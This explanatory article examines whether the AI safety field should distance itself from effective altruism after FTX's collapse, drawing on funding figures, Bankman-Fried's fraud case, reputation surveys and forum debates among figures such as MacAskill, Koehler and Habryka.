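# Should AI safety distance itself from effective altruism after FTX?

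## How was AI safety tied to effective altruism, and what did the FTX collapse change?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then do it. AI safety is technical and policy work to prevent severe harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI systems. During the 2010s, EA supplied much of AI safety's early money, staff and meeting places. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was EA's best-known donor, and prosecutors later proved that he had defrauded FTX's customers of billions of dollars. People in both groups then began to argue over whether AI safety should distance itself from EA.

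The movement took shape in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. It asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. In 2011 MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers service. Some of its early advice was to "earn to give", meaning to take a highly paid job and donate much of the salary. In 2012 Ord and MacAskill founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the main EA conferences and online forum and supports local groups. McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, traces the moral argument back to Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 that failing to give to disaster relief is as bad as walking past a drowning child. EA added measurement to this argument. Its members compare "cause areas", meaning problems such as global health, animal welfare or AI safety, and direct money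 and careers to where they expect them to do the most good.

### Why AI safety grew up inside EA

Global health and animal welfare had charities, professions and budgets long before effective altruism (EA) existed, but AI safety had very little of this. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* wrote that the older causes exist independently of EA, while AI safety "grew up inside EA". Another commenter roughly estimated that EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, when worldwide development assistance for health came to nearly $70 billion. EA's share was well under one per cent, so a malaria researcher can avoid effective altruists for a whole career. That would have been hard for an AI safety researcher for most of the 2010s. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects estimates that the entire field spent about $9 million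 in 2017 and that EA spent about $40 million on it in 2019.

AI safety did not begin in EA, though. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California dates from 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford from 2005. The field grew faster after Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an article on an EA website. EA contributed a reason to rank this problem above others and people who would act on that ranking.

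EA's reason for supporting AI safety came from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. The argument is largely arithmetic. McBain reports that MacAskill has given 10²⁴ (a one followed by 24 zeros) as a reasonable estimate of the number of people still to be born. On that figure, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, far more than any malaria programme could. Vaden Masrani, a computer scientist, replied that such estimates are made-up numbers that could be used to justify taking funding away from any charitable cause. Still, by 2022 about 40 per cent of EA's funding went to longtermist causes, according to a count by *The Economist* that McBain cites.

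Many people in AI safety never needed this reasoning. A third commenter on the forum post observed that many "EA" AI safety workers do not accept cause neutrality, the principle of choosing a problem only after comparing it with all others. They think AI may kill a great many people fairly soon, and they want to prevent that. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, was similarly ambiguous about the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and MIRI, writing that a fair number believed in EA or at least shared its view of how much AI matters.

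AI safety and EA shared social circles, offices and conferences. Former members told McBain that people in EA worked together, socialised together, slept together and went to the same therapists, and that donors, executives, trustees and beneficiaries were often old friends. Bostrom's institute shared office space with CEA for many years, as a critic of both recalled in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. EA conferences focused so much on AI safety that people from other causes began to ask whether they should still come. One forum user who worked in global health asked the organisers of a Boston conference before applying, and learned that they expected about 10 per cent of attendees to share that focus. Even so, another forum user met someone at the 2023 London conference who had completed an AI safety fellowship without knowing that EA conferences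 covered the subject.

The strongest tie between AI safety and effective altruism (EA) was money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, it had put about $336 million into AI safety, roughly 12 per cent of all its giving. The second-largest funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a prominent EA donor, and had given about $53 million. Smaller grants to individuals often came from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, which got around half its money from Open Philanthropy.

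### What FTX gave, and how it ended

Bankman-Fried came from this community. He was a mathematics student when MacAskill met him and suggested that he earn to give. He went into finance, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and later FTX. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, which pledged to spend up to $1 billion in its first year. Its chief executive and advisers were all prominent in EA. MacAskill, an unpaid adviser, also chaired the trustees of Effective Ventures UK, an umbrella body for EA charities, which received $36.5 million from the fund.

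The large totals that circulated after the collapse overstate how much AI safety received in gifts. One press count came to more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500 million of that bought shares in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. Kahn's figure of $160 million covers the Future Fund's pledges to all its causes. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the soundest estimate, about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, based on the fund's own grants database. That estimate excludes grants made after 1 August, because many of them had to be returned, and it may still be too high if the fund never paid some of the earlier ones.

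Thirty-two million dollars in half a year was a lot for AI safety, on which Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million in the whole of 2023. The Future Fund's grants included $5 million to Ought for Elicit, an AI research tool, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, and $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars training programme. Of the $132 million the fund had committed by mid-June 2022, about $20 million went to AI and $34 million to building up effective altruism.

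The fund's grantmaking also shows how closely funding followed personal acquaintance. The fund gave more than 100 people, whose names it kept private, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to distribute. By June, 60 of its 76 AI grants had come through these "regrantors", compared with 15 through a public call for applications. The system was meant to use their local knowledge, and it probably did, but it also gave researchers whom nobody in the network knew far fewer ways to get funding.

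The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many committed grants. MacAskill, who had signed the letter, wrote on Twitter that if those involved had committed fraud, "they entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He also rejected the suggestion from some people close to EA that the movement shared the blame (Fortune, 2022).

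Bahamian authorities arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022 and extradited him to the United States that month. On 2 November 2023, a New York jury convicted him on two counts of wire fraud and five of conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder money. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, FTX told customers that it held their deposits safely and separately, but Bankman-Fried channelled billions of dollars of those deposits to Alameda. He also had FTX's code altered so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited sums. The money went on investments, property, political donations and Alameda's debts. On 28 March 2024 (Fortune, 2024), Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. He lost an appeal in June 2026, the same week he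 applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). His conviction still stood in August, according to the network's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

When FTX collapsed, some grantees had already hired staff or left jobs because they had been promised grants that would no longer be paid. Others had received their money but risked losing it, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover certain payments from the 90 days before it filed. In February 2023 recipients were asked to return their gifts or be pursued by the estate, and FTX was still trying to recover whatever it could during the trial that autumn, as Nover reported in *Hard Numbers*. Open Philanthropy provided emergency funding, including $753,162 in grants to individuals who had to rearrange their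 careers and separate support for affected organisations.

The FTX collapse removed one EA donor and left AI safety more dependent on the remaining two, so it did not loosen the field's financial tie to EA. Large sums from outside EA were only beginning to arrive. The British government, for example, announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023.

### The first attempts to blame AI safety

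On 15 November 2022, four days after FTX's bankruptcy, Kahn wrote in *Fortune* that AI researchers had split into two camps. The "AI safety" camp worried about future systems powerful enough to destroy humanity, while the "AI ethics" camp worried about harms that existing systems were causing, such as racist outputs and wrongful arrests. The split was bitter and had become tied to race and gender, since most prominent safety researchers were white men. Kahn predicted that if EA fell into disrepute, AI safety might well suffer too, losing grants and students who would otherwise have entered the field. He added that many in AI ethics would be content with that. Kahn doubted that dangerous AI was imminent, but he did not want the safety work to stop.

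Two weeks later, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, took a harder line in a *WIRED* essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022). She noted that the FTX scandal had put EA under scrutiny but argued that the scrutiny had missed a bigger problem. She described EA as an overwhelmingly white and male group whose ideology now drove the AI research agenda, leading to a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

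The claim about a race has some support. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all put money into Anthropic. When someone on the EA Forum asked what the movement had achieved, McBain reports, one member answered ruefully that it had played a substantial part in founding all three leading AI companies. Whether those companies made AI more or less dangerous is a separate dispute. Gebru's complaint would still apply if Bankman-Fried had been honest, because it concerns where the field's ideas and money come from. An AI safety organisation that merely took "effective altruism" off its website would not have addressed that complaint, though it might well have satisfied a politician or professor whose only worry was the fraud.

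### What "distance" can mean

People who argue about distance often mean different things by it, and some kinds of distance require giving up much more than others. The easiest is to drop the name. An organisation stops presenting itself as part of effective altruism (EA) but can leave everything else as it was. Its staff may call themselves "EA-adjacent", a label for people who share EA's ideas or contacts but don't call themselves effective altruists.

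Building separate institutions takes years. AI safety would need its own conferences, student groups and training programmes to recruit people directly rather than through EA. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* tentatively favours this course, with AI safety growing among machine-learning researchers and EA growing in other causes. The proposal involves no quarrel with EA and takes EA's existing relationship with global health as its model.

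Leaving the social network is more personal, because it involves friendships, shared houses and private recommendations. FTX gave people a specific reason to consider it. Many of Alameda's early staff had quit in 2018. In comments under the resignation letter, some of them and people who knew them said that warnings about Bankman-Fried's character had since circulated privately in EA. The commenters disagreed about how serious the warnings were and who in the leadership had heard them. None said anyone had foreseen fraud on this scale.

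People can also refuse effective altruist money, which in 2023 would have meant turning down most of the philanthropic funding available for AI safety. And they can reject the movement's ideas, by denying that causes can be ranked on a common scale or that the trillions of people who might live in the future should count for most in the ranking. Someone who rejects these ideas may still work on AI safety because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now.

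A person can favour one of these and oppose another. In the same comments, a member of Lightcone, which had a Future Fund grant, said he had long considered Bankman-Fried dishonest and had told colleagues to limit their dealings with him. He took the grant anyway because he thought money from a bad source may still do good if the donor gives it openly and willingly. But he steered Lightcone towards a different funder for a property loan, since a long-term relationship with FTX seemed to him much worse than a gift. Another commenter proposed that grantees publicly state their reservations about a donor on the day they accept the money, and pointed to MIRI, which has published a good deal of criticism of Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder.

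## How badly did FTX damage EA's reputation, and with whom?

Dropping the EA name protects an AI safety organisation only if the people it deals with think worse of EA than they used to. In June 2023 Ben West, then interim managing director of CEA, compiled the available surveys in *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* and concluded that the collapse had not changed feelings about EA very much overall. Four months later a pseudonymous EA Forum user published figures on pledges, donations and subscriptions, and concluded that the damage was serious and likely to get worse. West relied mostly on stated opinions, many of them from people outside EA, while the forum user measured the behaviour of people in or near the movement. Neither had data on the officials, machine-learning researchers and technology workers whose opinions matter most to AI safety.

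### The public and students

Most Americans have never heard of EA, so FTX cannot have turned them against it. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans, 22 per cent said they were familiar with effective altruism, but people often claim to know phrases that merely sound familiar. Rethink Priorities, which runs the main survey of EA members, therefore asks people who recognise the term to explain what it means. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) estimated that 16 per cent of adults would claim to have heard of EA that October, but that only about 3 per cent really had, or 1 per cent on a stricter test. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reported a similar figure, 2.6 per cent, from a survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, before FTX collapsed.

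Rethink Priorities also asked what people thought of EA before and after the collapse. West reported that about 99 per cent of those who knew of EA did not mention FTX, and that attitudes among those who knew of EA were positive and may have improved. The few who knew of both rated EA much lower, by 1.5 standard deviations (d = −1.5). If ratings follow a bell curve, that puts the average person who knew about FTX below about 93 per cent of those who did not. But the estimate is very uncertain, and people who already disliked EA may have been more likely to notice its link with FTX.

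Later polls found the same pattern. Rethink Priorities questioned 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 for *Pulse*, its series of large surveys on charitable giving. Among those who passed a strict test of knowing what EA was, 51 per cent felt positive about it and 38 per cent negative, according to *Pulse 2024*. Nine people alluded to FTX when they explained the term. All nine felt negative about EA, and they made up more than half of those who passed and felt that way. Since under 1 per cent of adults passed, the nine may be about a fifth of those who did, which is hard to reconcile with the 99 per cent who had not mentioned FTX a year earlier. Part of the explanation may be that the test counted anyone who mentioned an EA scandal as knowing what EA was.

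In early 2025, the second wave of a Rethink Priorities survey, covering about 5,600 adults, found that 16 per cent had heard of FTX, down from 19 per cent the previous summer. People who had heard of both FTX and EA still rated EA lower on average (4.4) than people who had heard only of EA (5.6). When the researchers described EA to people who had never heard of it, 57 per cent responded positively and 7 per cent negatively.

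Students matter more to AI safety than the general public, because many of its researchers come through university groups. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed students on American campuses, and 233 of them had encountered EA. Only 13 of these (5.6 per cent) brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, CEA also asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

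The campus survey probably missed some of the damage. Interviewers asked students what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. A student who joined a group in 2021 and thought less of EA after the fraud could answer both questions truthfully without mentioning FTX. A better test would have been to ask people directly whether they had any concerns about EA, as one reader of West's compilation suggested.

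### EA's own members

The collapse did far more damage inside the movement. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* draws on answers from 1,312 people in December 2022, most of whom responded as an extra part of the annual EA survey. They rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. Memory may exaggerate such a change, but satisfaction was also lower among people who happened to fill in the annual survey after the news broke than among those who had filled it in before. This was true of both newcomers and committed members.

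West reported that satisfaction fell by 0.5 to 1 point and stressed that the average was still about 7.5. Several readers thought this made the fall sound too small. Someone whose satisfaction is 3 out of 10 will probably leave rather than fill in a survey, so one reader had only ever seen results on such scales between about 7 and 9.5, and half a point is about a fifth of that range. Of the 951 people with scores for before and after, 43 per cent became less satisfied, 53 per cent stayed the same and 4 per cent became more satisfied. Two-thirds of the declines were of a single point.

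Members lost more faith in EA's institutions than in its ideas. Fifty-eight per cent said the crisis had made them concerned about organisations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy, and 31 per cent had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures. Only 25 per cent had new concerns about EA's principles. But 38 per cent said they were now less likely to associate with EA in public, a finding West left out of his compilation.

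The EA members closest to AI safety were the least shaken by FTX. Rethink Priorities found that the more priority people gave to longtermist causes, including AI risk, the less concerned they were on every question, and the less likely they were to say they would avoid publicly associating with EA. If AI safety people wanted distance from EA, disillusionment was probably not the main reason. Many of them still trusted EA but worried about what others thought of it.

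Trust did not recover over the following year. In a follow-up survey of 398 members between December 2023 and January 2024, trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than just after the collapse. Trust in 80,000 Hours may have slipped as well, but the change was too small to be sure. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 in late 2022. By then 31 per cent had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Satisfied members had done this too, which suggests many dropped the name as a tactic. FTX was no longer the main complaint. Of those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13 per cent gave FTX as a very important reason, while 22 per cent named how EA chooses its causes, often because they thought it favoured AI too much.

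Average satisfaction was 7.11 in a full survey in 2024, not significantly different from 7.26 in 2020. People who had left the movement were unlikely to answer, so the survey may overstate the recovery.

### Pledges, donors and subscribers

The pseudonymous forum user took most of the October 2023 figures from public dashboards kept by CEA and EA Funds. Giving What We Can was gaining new pledgers about 70 per cent more slowly than in 2022. The EA newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost an average of 153 a month. The monthly number of donors to EA Funds first fell year on year in December 2022, and by September 2023 it was down about 20 per cent. The number of donors normally rose by 36 per cent between November and December, when people do much of their charitable giving, but in 2022 it rose by 6 per cent.

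Some of this had causes other than the damage FTX did to EA's reputation. FTX had been paying for a good deal of outreach, so some growth was lost because that funding ended. Publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had pushed up several figures in the second half of 2022, which made 2023 look worse by comparison. Giving What We Can had no pledge drive in January 2023. Other scandals followed within months, including a case of sexual misconduct by a senior figure and anger over the purchase of a historic abbey as a conference venue. The newsletter figures are the hardest to explain without reputational damage, because a shortage of outreach money would slow new sign-ups but would not make existing readers unsubscribe. However, the dashboard showed only the net change, not how many readers unsubscribed.

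80,000 Hours did much better. One of its staff replied with figures that dipped in early 2023 but otherwise held up, and argued that EA was returning to a normal rate of growth after an exceptional year. The forum user answered that several of the longest-running measures had grown for years and were now flat or falling. Another commenter added that public interest in AI had risen sharply in 2023, which should have helped every EA organisation that worked on it. The table gives August 2023 projections for the whole year.

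| Measure | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|
| New Giving What We Can pledges | −44% |
| Wikipedia views of "effective altruism" | −27% |
| Google searches for effective altruism | −21% |
| 80,000 Hours advice calls | +2% |
| 80,000 Hours newsletter subscribers | +74% |
| 80,000 Hours job board clicks | +89% |
| Wikipedia views of pages on AI safety and AI extinction risk | +213% |
| Google searches for existential risk from advanced AI | +269% |

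Both estimates show a fall in pledges, but its size is uncertain because the projected fall is smaller than the forum user's 70 per cent. The falls in searches and page views partly reflect the burst of curiosity about EA when FTX collapsed. The last two rows matter most for AI safety. Interest in its subject roughly tripled in the year after the collapse, while interest in EA shrank. The collapse clearly did not stop people from taking AI risk seriously, and by late 2023 AI safety had a growing audience that had not come through EA.

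West and the forum user disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. West had written that fundraising for particular causes was almost unaffected, while fundraising for EA community-building had suffered mildly to moderately, even excluding the loss of FTX's own donations. The forum user accepted that most outsiders had never heard of EA, but expected many of them to learn of it through Bankman-Fried's trial, which would be the worst possible introduction. The later polls found no such jump in awareness.

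EA eventually began to grow again. *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) reported that participation in CEA's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. The newsletter had close to 64,000 subscribers in early 2026, compared with about 59,500 at the end of 2022. The decline is hard to attribute to a bad reputation, because CEA had chosen not to pursue growth in 2024, as it acknowledged in *Stewardship*, its strategy for the following two years.

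### Policymakers, researchers and technology workers

An AI safety organisation needs legislators' aides to take its calls and machine-learning researchers to read its papers. No survey asked these people about EA before and after FTX. A reader suspected that opinion of EA had fallen much further among machine-learning researchers, academics and the technology scene around San Francisco than among EA members or the public, and asked West whether anyone planned to study those groups. West knew of no such plans but thought the data would be useful.

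General polls cannot settle how badly FTX damaged EA's reputation with people who work on AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20,000 Americans work in AI policy and AI research, that all of them know of EA, and that the share who think well of it falls from 80 to 30 per cent. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, of whom about 1 per cent, or 2.6 million, know of EA. A poll of 5,600 adults would include, on average, 0.4 people from the AI group and about 56 who know of EA. The 10,000 who changed their minds would lower approval among all those who know of EA by 0.4 percentage points, but the margin of error on 56 responses is around 12 points either way. The poll would therefore miss a disaster for AI safety that a survey of just 200 people from the AI group, before and after, would have detected.

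The remaining evidence is anecdotal. West had heard that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. He found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy, like those elsewhere, overestimated how much outsiders cared about EA's troubles. Someone at EA Netherlands reported that friendly organisations had explicitly said they did not want to be publicly associated with the group, because the EA brand put off people they depended on, particularly in the United States. The writer would not name the organisations, so readers can't tell how many there were or whether any worked on AI. Still, this is stronger evidence than the rumour West had heard, because the organisations were acting on their view of the brand.

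Some AI researchers also distrusted EA-funded work. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the reaction to a survey of AI researchers about existential risk by the research group AI Impacts. Because AI Impacts had received money from EA Funds and other EA backers, some researchers suggested that the movement had influenced how the group framed its questions. Their complaint, like Gebru's, was about EA's agenda rather than the fraud.

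In November 2023, about two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Press reports linked the board's decision to EA, and many also mentioned FTX. *The Wall Street Journal* called the affair "another blow to the movement", weeks after the conviction of its most prominent backer. *Semafor* ran the headline "The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy" and listed FTX as the first blow. When one forum user searched for "Effective Altruism OpenAI", all the top results mentioned FTX, although one was Gebru's essay from the year before.

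Forum users disagreed about whether such mentions of FTX changed anyone's opinion. One read through Twitter posts about EA and found the first reference to FTX in the thirty-sixth, after complaints that EA was too worried about AI or too full of technology workers. Another sorted the posts differently and found three references in the first ten. Either count is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought. But the OpenAI affair did make people who had known EA only for the fraud aware of its interest in AI. The top comment on one Reddit thread about the board came from someone who had first heard of EA when FTX collapsed and had only recently learned that EA had anything to do with AI.

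## What are the arguments for and against separation?

Some people who ran EA organisations thought the shared name was a problem because it let trouble in one cause spread to the others. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, complained that EA confuses outsiders by lumping together global health, catastrophic risks and longtermism, under a label that seems self-righteous and "punchable". Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours thought people would attack separate groups less if one simply said it was trying to make powerful AI go well and another did the same for pandemics. Neither would have to argue that its cause mattered more than other people's, and bad publicity for one would be less likely to hurt the other.

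Bowerman's colleague Koehler (2023), in *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, quoted both remarks and was mostly unpersuaded. She doubted that headlines and a few months of Twitter posts showed what people thought of EA, and she asked for systematic measures. The surveys described above found little harm among the public but left out officials and machine-learning researchers, so nobody has measured the damage among the groups where it would hurt AI safety most. Koehler also thought that ranking causes, though it annoys people, is a large part of what draws them to EA, and that a position worth holding is sometimes worth being attacked for. That is a good reason for EA to keep its character, but it is less relevant to a think tank seeking a meeting with a legislator who has never thought about comparing causes.

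Karnofsky had also worried that building up EA might attract or empower more people like Bankman-Fried. Koehler guessed that high stakes and grand ambitions attract such people, and that any field devoted to preventing catastrophe would offer both. She admitted that this was speculation, and that EA's focus on "the good" in the abstract might also attract them because it is associated with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. If her guess is right, a separate AI safety field would need the same protections against reckless donors that EA needed in 2022.

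### Recruiting without EA's premises

Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist EA community, made another argument for separation in a July 2022 memo, four months before FTX failed. The memo, later published as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023), argued that recruiters who prioritize existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should talk more about those risks and about transformative technology, and less about EA and longtermism. Her reasoning doesn't depend on EA's reputation, because people can work on AI safety without sharing EA's premises.

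The best evidence for this comes from universities. *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (community building) is a June 2023 account by an organiser who ran an EA group at Stanford and then helped set up an AI alignment group at MIT. With similar publicity for both, MIT's AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as its EA programmes. About two dozen students with strong results in international olympiads and research contests, or with substantial research experience, joined the AI programmes, while very few such students joined the EA ones. The organiser reported slightly smaller gaps at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. Graduate students and professors were also easier to interest in AI safety than in EA.

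The organiser conceded, though, that applications might not lead to careers. Students with firm ethical commitments may be more likely to change their plans permanently than students who are excited by the technology, some of whom may end up building more powerful AI instead of making it safer. The organiser thought the field could tolerate more than ten people going into that work for each one who went into safety, and believed the real ratio was much lower. Many of the people the organiser expected to matter most had also joined EA first and moved to AI later, and would not have joined an AI safety group at the start.

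### Protecting EA from AI safety

MacAskill wanted separation for nearly the opposite reason. In a comment that a reader quoted under *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* in September 2023, he worried that AI safety would "end up eating EA". He said he felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk. He wrote that someone who thinks the world may end soon will see anyone who disagrees as useless at best. Local groups made this worse, because organisers can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than members who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

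He proposed giving AI safety its own movement so that EA could go back to asking how to do the most good, and offer several answers. He thought that question would still be worth asking if AI progress slowed, if AI safety attracted so much attention that it no longer needed EA's help, or if the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong. Tom Barnes, who wrote the post, reached a similar conclusion. The philosopher Michael Plant agreed in the comments, comparing EA to a university, where people learn what their options are and then leave to work on one of them, while new students arrive.

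One critic of this plan asked why EA should take money and time from its own community-building, which was already short of both, to build another movement. She thought EA should take credit for noticing AI risk early, and that people who reach AI safety through EA's principles should not have to leave EA to work on it. Another commenter feared that separate conferences would end conversations between people working on different causes, which were one of the few checks on the conformity MacAskill disliked. A third replied that many AI safety people would still come to EA events. All three were guessing, because hardly any separate conferences existed yet.

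### Habryka's break with the community

Oliver Habryka's reasons for distance had little to do with EA's image. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains the online forum LessWrong and in August 2021 opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, EA and rationality. Many AI safety researchers came from the rationalists, a community close to EA that is concerned with better reasoning. Between 500 and 600 people used the office, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. In January 2023 Lightcone announced that it would close the office at the end of March.

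Habryka and Pace (2023), in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, published the messages they had sent to the people who worked there explaining the closure. Habryka wrote that the office was only worth running if the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted that "even before FTX", and a list he wrote in October 2022 gives his reasons. People worried about AI seemed to be responsible for a good deal of the progress towards the systems they feared. Much alignment research looked to him like ordinary work on making AI more capable, and many researchers seemed to care more about making the field look respectable than about solving its problem. Influential people had privately asked him to remove posts from LessWrong, including some about how little OpenAI seemed to care about alignment, without first arguing against them.

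FTX's collapse strengthened these doubts. Habryka thought the company was an extreme case of habits he saw throughout the community, such as laxness about honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results. He said he could judge the moral character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than he had been able to judge that of FTX's. He would also have felt better about a world without the three leading AI companies, all of which the community had helped to found. His colleague Ben Pace had noticed more careerists arriving as the money grew. Someone who used the office told Pace that truly curious newcomers asked much the same questions as those trying to learn how to get rewarded. Pace had often invited people because they were in good standing with the community or its big funders, but he no longer trusted that as a way to choose people.

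On this view, dropping the EA name to look better would repeat the original mistake. Days after FTX failed, Habryka urged EA organisations to stop playing "dumb PR games", which he thought were a main cause of the disaster, and to discuss openly what had gone wrong even if it exposed them to lawsuits. He considered his decision not to share his concerns about FTX more widely one of the worst mistakes of his career. His complaint was about AI safety as much as EA, so renaming the field while keeping the same donors, friendships and incentives would not address it.

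Some readers of the announcement could not see what the founding of OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with an office in 2023. Habryka suspected that some of his gloom was ordinary regret at seeing a community he liked become more professional. Lightcone also continued to bring people together at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mostly hosts events and charges for them. Between 10 and 20 people work there permanently, compared with more than 100 at the old office. When a reader asked whether this was just a more polished version of the same thing, the team answered that charging made relationships less sycophantic and that it now chose much more carefully whom to support. But Habryka became more critical of EA. On his EA Forum profile, which he has deactivated, he now writes that his best guess is that EA is "causing large harm for the world", although he still thinks many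 of its principles are important.

### What AI safety would lose

Koehler supported moving some resources from EA to particular fields, but not most of them. She thought people rarely ask whether their whole field is a good idea unless they and the people around them are trying to do good in general. EA also makes it easier to change fields, because its members already know people in several. It gives attention to questions that fall between fields, such as how AI affects the risk of nuclear war, and to strange new problems that have no field yet. And since many members are willing to change what they work on, they can move later to a cause with a strong case. If EA divided its people among separate fields now, mistakes in the division would be hard to correct.

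A researcher who replied to Koehler argued that an organisation with one cause will almost never announce that its cause has become less important, because doing so would give its donors a reason to leave. His own team covered several causes, and he found that working on each one helped keep the team honest about the others. Jaime Sevilla, another commenter, argued on the other side that people can talk about EA in the abstract for years and fool themselves that they are doing good, whereas they soon find out if they are wrong when they do concrete work. The MIT organiser favoured AI safety groups but partly supported Koehler. In the organiser's experience, those groups put less emphasis on careful reasoning than EA groups did, and adding it felt slightly unnatural.

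In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) defended building EA solely on the grounds that it would help AI go well. She argued that nobody yet has a method that more people and money could simply scale up. Researchers had only recently begun to study some dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, and common sense gives little guidance on whether AI systems should have rights. She concluded that people need to reason openly about right and wrong and change course as they learn, in an industry where money and status discourage this. She thought the professional AI safety community avoided such questions to seem normal. She accepted that a new, purpose-built movement might do better than EA, but expected it to take too long and probably fail.

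Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that EA no longer had the flexibility Koehler praised. She thought it had become a talent programme for Anthropic, and that its support for the company was never open to question. Ben West answered that EA members did a disproportionate share of the unglamorous work. He roughly estimated that they made up under a quarter of the trust and safety staff at leading AI companies, but over 80 per cent of the people on the scrappiest safety projects he had joined. Elmore did not dispute his numbers, but she worried about where most ambitious EA members would end up after training in technical safety, which West's figures do not measure.

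### Candour about the connection

Matt Reardon, who posts on the EA Forum as Mjreard, argued in 2025 that people with obvious EA histories harm themselves by being evasive about them. His examples included remarks by Anthropic staff. He reasoned that anyone who asks them about EA probably knows part of the answer already, so a vague reply looks dishonest and makes the connection seem worse than it is. He suggested that they say plainly how they were involved and where they now disagree. He also saw a free-rider problem, because each person who drops the label may gain a little but makes those who keep it look more suspect. He attributed the evasiveness to trauma, since people who had built their lives around EA saw it humiliated within days and went on believing that everyone else was still thinking about it.

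Commenters offered other reasons for avoiding the name:

- **Disagreement.** EA members argue about whether anyone should try to build very powerful AI at all. People at Anthropic have taken a side, so they may honestly not want others to associate them with that debate.
- **Betrayal.** One woman had stopped calling herself an effective altruist before FTX, after EA leaders brushed aside her complaint about a writer whose politics alarmed her. She thought others might feel the same about leaders who had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried.
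- **Confusion.** She also compared the label to calling oneself a Christian in front of someone who has only met Mormons. It would be true, but the listener would get the wrong idea.

These replies weaken Reardon's diagnosis more than his advice. Someone who left over a disagreement or a betrayal can say so in a sentence, which is the kind of answer he was asking for. One commenter admitted that she could not always tell her motives apart and might call her distance strategic when she was really protecting her status.

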